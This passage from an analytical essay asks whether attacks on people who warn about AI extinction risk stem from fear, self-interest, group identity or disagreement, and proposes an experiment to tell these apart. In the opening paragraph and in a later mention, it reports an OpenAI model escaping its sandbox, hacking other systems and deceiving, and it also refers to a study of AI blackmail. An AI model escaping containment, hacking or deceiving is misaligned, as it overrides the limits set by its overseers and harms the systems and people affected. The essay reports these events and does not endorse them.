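Between the rounds, the full extent of an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, became known. Engagious said an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", a closed environment for running software safely, then hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They stopped treating talk of catastrophic risk as fearmongering, and the new script persuaded conservatives as well as liberals.

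A missing remedy is a poor explanation for the first round, because participants dismissed the danger even though they liked the remedies. They heard about the danger before the policies, so they may have judged it before they knew about any remedy. But participants in the second round heard about them in the same order and took the danger seriously. Between the rounds, Engagious had changed the evidence for the threat but not the remedies.

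The more frightening script horrified participants, yet they were less dismissive, which also counts against fear control. If people had called the warnings fearmongering to calm themselves down, more fear should have given them more reason to do so. One would expect this result from people who had doubted the claim on its merits and then received better evidence. The popular policies may still have kept their fear manageable, since Engagious never tested the incident without those policies.

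Participants were just as critical of an optimistic script about AI that Engagious played them. They didn't believe many of its promises about health, food production and the economy, or its description of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Fear control can't explain this disbelief, because these promises weren't frightening. People who reject extravagant hopes for AI may reject warnings of extravagant dangers for the same reason.

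The test is only suggestive, because Engagious reports no scores or group sizes and was looking for a persuasive case for regulation. It also changed other parts of the script. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have weakened that objection. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The second version also replaced a complaint that AI was making people dumber, which hadn't persuaded users who felt no dumber, with a more popular one that AI was dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the whole script more credible.

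Removing the executives may also have helped. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% believed AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% believed they do. People who distrust AI companies have an obvious reason to discount a warning from their executives, whether or not a remedy exists.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a 2023 experiment with short stories about AI risk, which also suggests that concrete details matter. The researchers kept the stories similar in length and tone to isolate the effect of vividness. They concluded that vivid stories make people more concerned, but left open whether more concern is a good thing. The Hugging Face account was vivid too, but it was also true, and Engagious' test can't show whether its vividness or its truth mattered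 more.

### Opinions of the messenger

No published experiment on AI extinction warnings appears to have varied threat and efficacy independently and measured attacks on the source. Roniger's hopeful article added a description of efforts to reduce the danger but also aroused less fear, so either change could explain its effects. Readers also rated the article's credibility, not the author's honesty or competence. In Engagious' groups, the charge of "fearmongering" questions a source's motives as well as its accuracy, but the firm does not report how many people made it or whom they had in mind.

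Experiments on other AI messages fill some of the gaps. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) examined whether a message's effect depends on collective scientific efficacy, roughly the belief that scientists can solve problems together. But the messages promoted beneficial uses of AI and contained no threat.

Brodeur varied the messenger in an online experiment on AI's environmental impact. Negative messages raised support for regulation, and it made very little difference whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. The messenger might matter more when the head of an AI company warns of extinction, because that person is also selling the product, while few readers would suspect a scientist or a journalist of profiting from a warning about AI's energy use.

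## Are attacks on people who warn about AI a fear control response?

Without an experiment, the best evidence about why people attack those who warn about AI is what the attackers have said in public. Most of them are politicians, investors or executives, whose motives may differ from those of a frightened member of the public. But they usually give reasons, and some have spoken about AI often enough that their statements can be compared from month to month.

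### From "doomer" to "hoax"

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than thirty insults that critics had used against people worried about AI, including "technopanic", "paranoid", "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". The list was compiled before ChatGPT, when most people had never used a capable chatbot, so terror is an unlikely motive for most of these insults.

A more recent label is "doomer". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that several super PACs (campaign groups that can raise unlimited money) apply it to the AI safety movement. The groups' backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. The groups accuse the movement of impeding American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included major donors to AI safety. But the word isn't always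 an attack. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, calls Eliezer Yudkowsky "Doomer-in-chief" while arguing that people worried about AI deserve a fairer hearing.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, went further in November 2025 and blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He said it was funded by donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has many members who worry about human extinction. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calculates that a few such donors have spent over $1 billion on existential risk from AI. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits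 outweigh its harms.

The polling is weak evidence for this, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides what these donors spend. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers the donors talk about.

Sacks has given better arguments. In August 2025 he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because none of five closely competing American companies had pulled ahead, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He added that this could change. His point is a reasonable reply to the fear that one company's AI will dominate the others, but it doesn't address the fear that companies will lose control of their systems. In January, Fortune (2026) reported another reason, that pessimism could lose America the AI race.

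In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. He was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint (described in Fortune, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, then told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "doomers" have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He was equally scornful of people who promise everyone a beachside home, and complained that extreme predictions had not come true.

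Altman's own response was milder. He accepted that criticism was valid given the stakes and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026).

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, blamed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calling the attack "the logical outcome" of its title, which he misquoted. Wright accepts that people may argue that some kinds of speech make violence more likely, but he denies that the speakers are morally responsible for it. Such an argument concerns only the effects of a warning, and a warning that inspires a crime could still be true.

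The harshest attacks came from Trump on 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes him as saying that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. His reasons were that only China was happy about the campaign and that no industry's leaders had ever before asked for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

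Trump's tone was milder in November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, and said that the risks were manageable. This was not a complete change of position, since *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had reported on 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, that he was not against some guardrails.

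### A warning that many people welcomed

Six days before Trump's posts, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts. In the first, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

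Similar warnings had attracted much less attention. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

Many prominent responses to Coxon were supportive. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Another Anthropic safety researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was working on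 a bill to pause AI development.

This fits poorly with the prediction that people attack the messenger when a threat comes without a remedy. Coxon's readers learned that they might die, and then a senior colleague told them that nobody had a plan to prevent it. If low efficacy reliably made people derogate a source, Coxon should have been an ideal target. But views don't measure agreement, because they include people who opened the thread to laugh at it as well as people who were alarmed.

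Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the thread's reach. One is that Americans were already angry with the AI industry over data centres. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not good. The other is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they encounter it, and so repeat it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

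Neither explanation depends on efficacy, but the data-centre disputes may have given people some sense that they could act. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. People who had seen their neighbours stop a data centre had some reason to believe that ordinary people could restrain AI companies. This is speculation, since nobody asked Coxon's readers what they thought they could do. OpenAI's models had also attacked Hugging Face in July, which could have made his warning more believable whatever people thought about remedies.

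*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, argues that Coxon had moved in effective altruist circles before he worked on advanced AI, and that he resigned as part of an organised publicity strategy. If Goertzel is right about the history, people should be slower to infer that Coxon was alarmed by what he saw inside the companies. They would still have just as much reason to worry about whether the companies are acting responsibly, which his colleagues could judge for themselves.

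### Five explanations

Fear control is only one possible reason for these attacks. Critics may also find the danger implausible, have money or power at stake, be siding with their own group against another, or have considered the arguments and disagreed. Implausibility here means a quick judgement that the whole idea is far-fetched, whereas someone in reasoned disagreement knows the case and rejects part of it. The explanations make different predictions:

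| Explanation | Who attacks | How afraid they are | Effect of a credible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear control | People who think catastrophe is likely and prevention hopeless | Very afraid, at least before they attack | Fewer attacks |
| Judged implausibility | People who find the danger far-fetched, whatever their job or politics | Not afraid | Almost none |
| Economic or political interest | People who would lose money, power or votes if others heeded the warning | Anything from calm to terrified | More attacks if the remedy would cost them something |
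| Group identity | People who see the warning as coming from a rival group | Anything from calm to terrified | Depends on which group proposes it |
| Reasoned disagreement | People who know the arguments and reject a step in them | Often calm, though they may fear some other danger | Fewer attacks only if they had objected to the lack of a workable solution |

Fear control fits the public record worst. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump told a conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over". In Witte's model, a person who believes this perceives no threat and so has no fear to control. The denial could result from earlier fear, and nobody measured how Trump felt before he posted. But he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. If he meant it, his perceived efficacy was very high, and Witte's model would predict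 danger control.

Altman is a better candidate, because he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he had presumably perceived a threat. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reports that after Anthropic unveiled a model it considered too powerful to release widely, and Amodei repeated his warning about mass unemployment, Altman called this "fear-based marketing". But by September he was publicly supporting Amodei's call to slow down and asking the government for help with international coordination. Growing alarm had made him less hostile to Amodei, so commercial rivalry seems a more likely explanation for the earlier remark.

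Goertzel's attack doesn't look much like fear control either. He concedes that Coxon is technically able and seems sincere. A frightened person who wanted to stop believing a warning would gain most by denying those two things.

The man accused of attacking Altman's home seems to have been the most afraid of the people in these events, and his alleged target builds AI. Wright suspects that such anger grows when people see wealthy opponents blocking the ordinary political routes to regulation. If so, a lack of collective efficacy may make some frightened people hostile towards whoever they think is producing the danger, rather than towards those who warn about it.

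Many people reject the warnings because they find them implausible. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considers the risks overblown, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. But people can disbelieve a warning without attacking the person who gave it. The YouTuber Hank Green, who made a sponsored episode for ControlAI, leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but says he takes all sides seriously.

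Disbelief can still turn into hostility without fear. Suppose a critic is certain that AI could never threaten humanity, and then sees the heads of three AI companies warn that it might. The critic needs to explain this, and the obvious explanations are that the executives are foolish or lying. Trump's question about why business leaders would ask for ruinous regulation invites the second explanation. Offering this critic a remedy would be pointless, because the critic doesn't believe the threat exists. Better evidence might help, as it seemed to in Engagious' focus groups after the Hugging Face incident.

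Self-interest predicts who attacks better than fear control does. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Wright reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given $50 million to a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, and that an investor who argued against regulation on Sacks's podcast runs a firm with billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. The timing of Trump's posts also fits self-interest better. They followed an essay in which Amodei proposed slower development as a remedy, and Trump attacked the remedy as fiercely as the warning. Under fear control, the remedy should have calmed him somewhat. The Republicans in Campbell and Kay's research reacted similarly to a carbon tax.

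But Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk would also lose money in a slowdown, and all three have called for more government oversight. Their critics reply that regulation would protect the leading companies from competitors. If a financial motive can explain both issuing a warning and attacking one, it can't be used to predict who will do which until somebody specifies in advance who would gain from which policy.

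Group identity explains the form of some attacks. Basu reads Trump's posts as treating the AI debate like one of his older political quarrels, because they group the warnings with the Russia investigation and climate change and accuse Democrats of spreading panic. Sacks has stressed that the "complex" he describes includes former Biden officials. He and his co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a "psyop" connected with the coming elections.

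However, party is a poor guide to who will attack. Cruz is a Republican, and the conservatives Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have endorsed the same declaration on AI policy as Sanders. The groups that matter may be smaller, such as technology investors on one side and effective altruists on the other. Goertzel's complaint that Coxon was an effective altruist before he was an AI researcher fits that pattern. If identity is the main cause, critics should accept a remedy more readily when their own side proposes it. Trump's willingness to accept guardrails that he would control is consistent with this, but a politician who simply likes power would do the same.

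Some criticism is reasoned disagreement, including Sacks's point about competition. The objections to AI risk that Yampolskiy sorts into six categories include claims that superintelligence is centuries away, that present harms deserve more attention, and that people could always turn a dangerous machine off. Some of these arguments are bad, but a person can make a bad argument sincerely and calmly. Other critics worry about AI themselves. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to both camps had polarised the field and distracted policymakers from civil rights.

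Reasoned disagreement can explain why someone would criticize an argument, but not why they would call its author a traitor. Most of the attacks probably have several causes. Sacks, for example, has a technical argument, a career in technology investment and a political employer whose record he has to defend, and it isn't clear from his posts how much each contributed.

### Diagnosing critics

Inferring that people who deny a terrible danger are terrified of it is circular if the only evidence of their fear is that they disagree. Anyone who rejected the warning, however calmly, would then count as evidence for the theory.

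Even if fear does make people more likely to attack, most attackers may not be afraid. Suppose that 20% of an audience is terrified and sees no remedy, and that 40% of this group calls a warning a hoax. Of the other 80%, who are not frightened, 30% call it a hoax because they find it absurd. The share of attackers who are terrified is then:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 25%

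Someone who assumed that every attacker was controlling fear would be wrong three times out of four.

Yampolskiy's paper makes this mistake even though it describes sceptics as smart and ethical people. It classifies the objection that most AI researchers are not worried as one of its "biased objections". But a survey can check whether most researchers are worried, and someone who has read such a survey may repeat the result without bias. The paper also compares sceptics to tobacco companies that denied the harms of smoking. Some sceptics may deserve the comparison, but establishing that would take evidence about what they privately believed.

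One of the motives Yampolskiy discusses is at least testable. The risk researcher Seth Baum has suggested that superintelligence threatens people's self-worth because it would outperform them, and that people with secure self-worth would be more willing to hear about it. An experimenter could test this with the self-affirmation exercises that Sherman and colleagues used with coffee drinkers.

The critics also offer explanations for why their opponents worry. Yampolskiy's list of insults includes "paranoid" and "AI anxiety", and Sacks attributes public worry to propaganda. Adelstein replied to Sacks that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Likewise, Nvidia's profits are not an argument against what Huang says.

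An accusation of manipulation isn't necessarily defensive either. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a YouTuber whose video about an experiment on AI blackmail flopped at first. It reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he justified with a detail deep in the research paper. A viewer who called the new title manipulative might be frightened, but might also have noticed what he did.

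### An experiment that could tell them apart

To test for fear control, researchers could randomly assign people to one of four groups. Everyone would read an article by the same writer, identified by name. The strong-threat version would explain how AI could cause human extinction, and the mild version would describe AI systems making harmful but limited mistakes. Half the readers of each version would then read about a credible remedy, such as an international agreement with inspections, along with evidence that similar agreements have worked and something readers could do to support it. The other half would read a passage of equal length on the history of computing.

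A second writer should supply the remedy, as the pharmacist does in the sunscreen example, so that nobody credits the first writer with it.

The researchers would need to measure fear twice, right after the article and again after the second passage. The first measurement matters most because it comes before the remedy and before people have had much time to talk themselves out of being afraid. Participants would then rate whether the article was exaggerated or distorted. Separately, they would rate the writer's competence, honesty and motives, and say whether they would trust the writer on another subject. The researchers should also check that the remedy made people more confident that they and others could reduce the danger.

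Suppose people rate their hostility to the writer from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Under fear control, the averages might be:

| | No remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | 40 | 40 |
| Strong threat | 52 | 48 |

The remedy reduces hostility by 4 points among people who read the strong version and not at all among the others, an interaction of 4 / 20 = 0.2 standard deviations. If fear control is the cause, the reduction should also occur mainly in people who were frightened at the first measurement. If the strong version made people hostile without frightening them, and the remedy changed nothing, implausibility or reasoned disagreement would be a better explanation.

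Other questions could distinguish between the remaining explanations. Before the experiment, participants would say how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, which party they supported, and whether they worked in technology or owned shares in it. If self-interest drives hostility, proposing a remedy should increase hostility among people who would bear the remedy's cost. To test whether group identity matters, the researchers could describe the writer as a conservative to half the participants and as a progressive to the rest. Participants whose criticism is reasoned should rate the article poorly but not the writer, and name particular steps in the argument when asked to explain.

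The experiment would have to be large, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and so combines the random error in four averages. If each group has n people, the standard error of the interaction is 2/√n standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For an interaction of 0.2:

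0.2 = 2.80 × 2/√n

√n = 28

n = 784

Four groups of 784 people make 3,136 in total. Detecting a simple difference of 0.2 between two groups would take only 392 people in each, or 784 in total. If the researchers tested hostility to the article and to the writer separately, and halved the significance level to account for the two tests, they would need about 949 people per group, or 3,796 in total.

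The true interaction may be smaller than 0.2. In Allen and Witte's pooled data, a stronger case for the remedy reduced defensive responses by only about 0.2 on average. An interaction that large would therefore probably require the remedy to work on frightened people and hardly at all on anyone else. If the true interaction were 0.1, the researchers would need 12,544 people. Voelkel and colleagues recruited more than that to test climate messages, so an experiment of that size is feasible.
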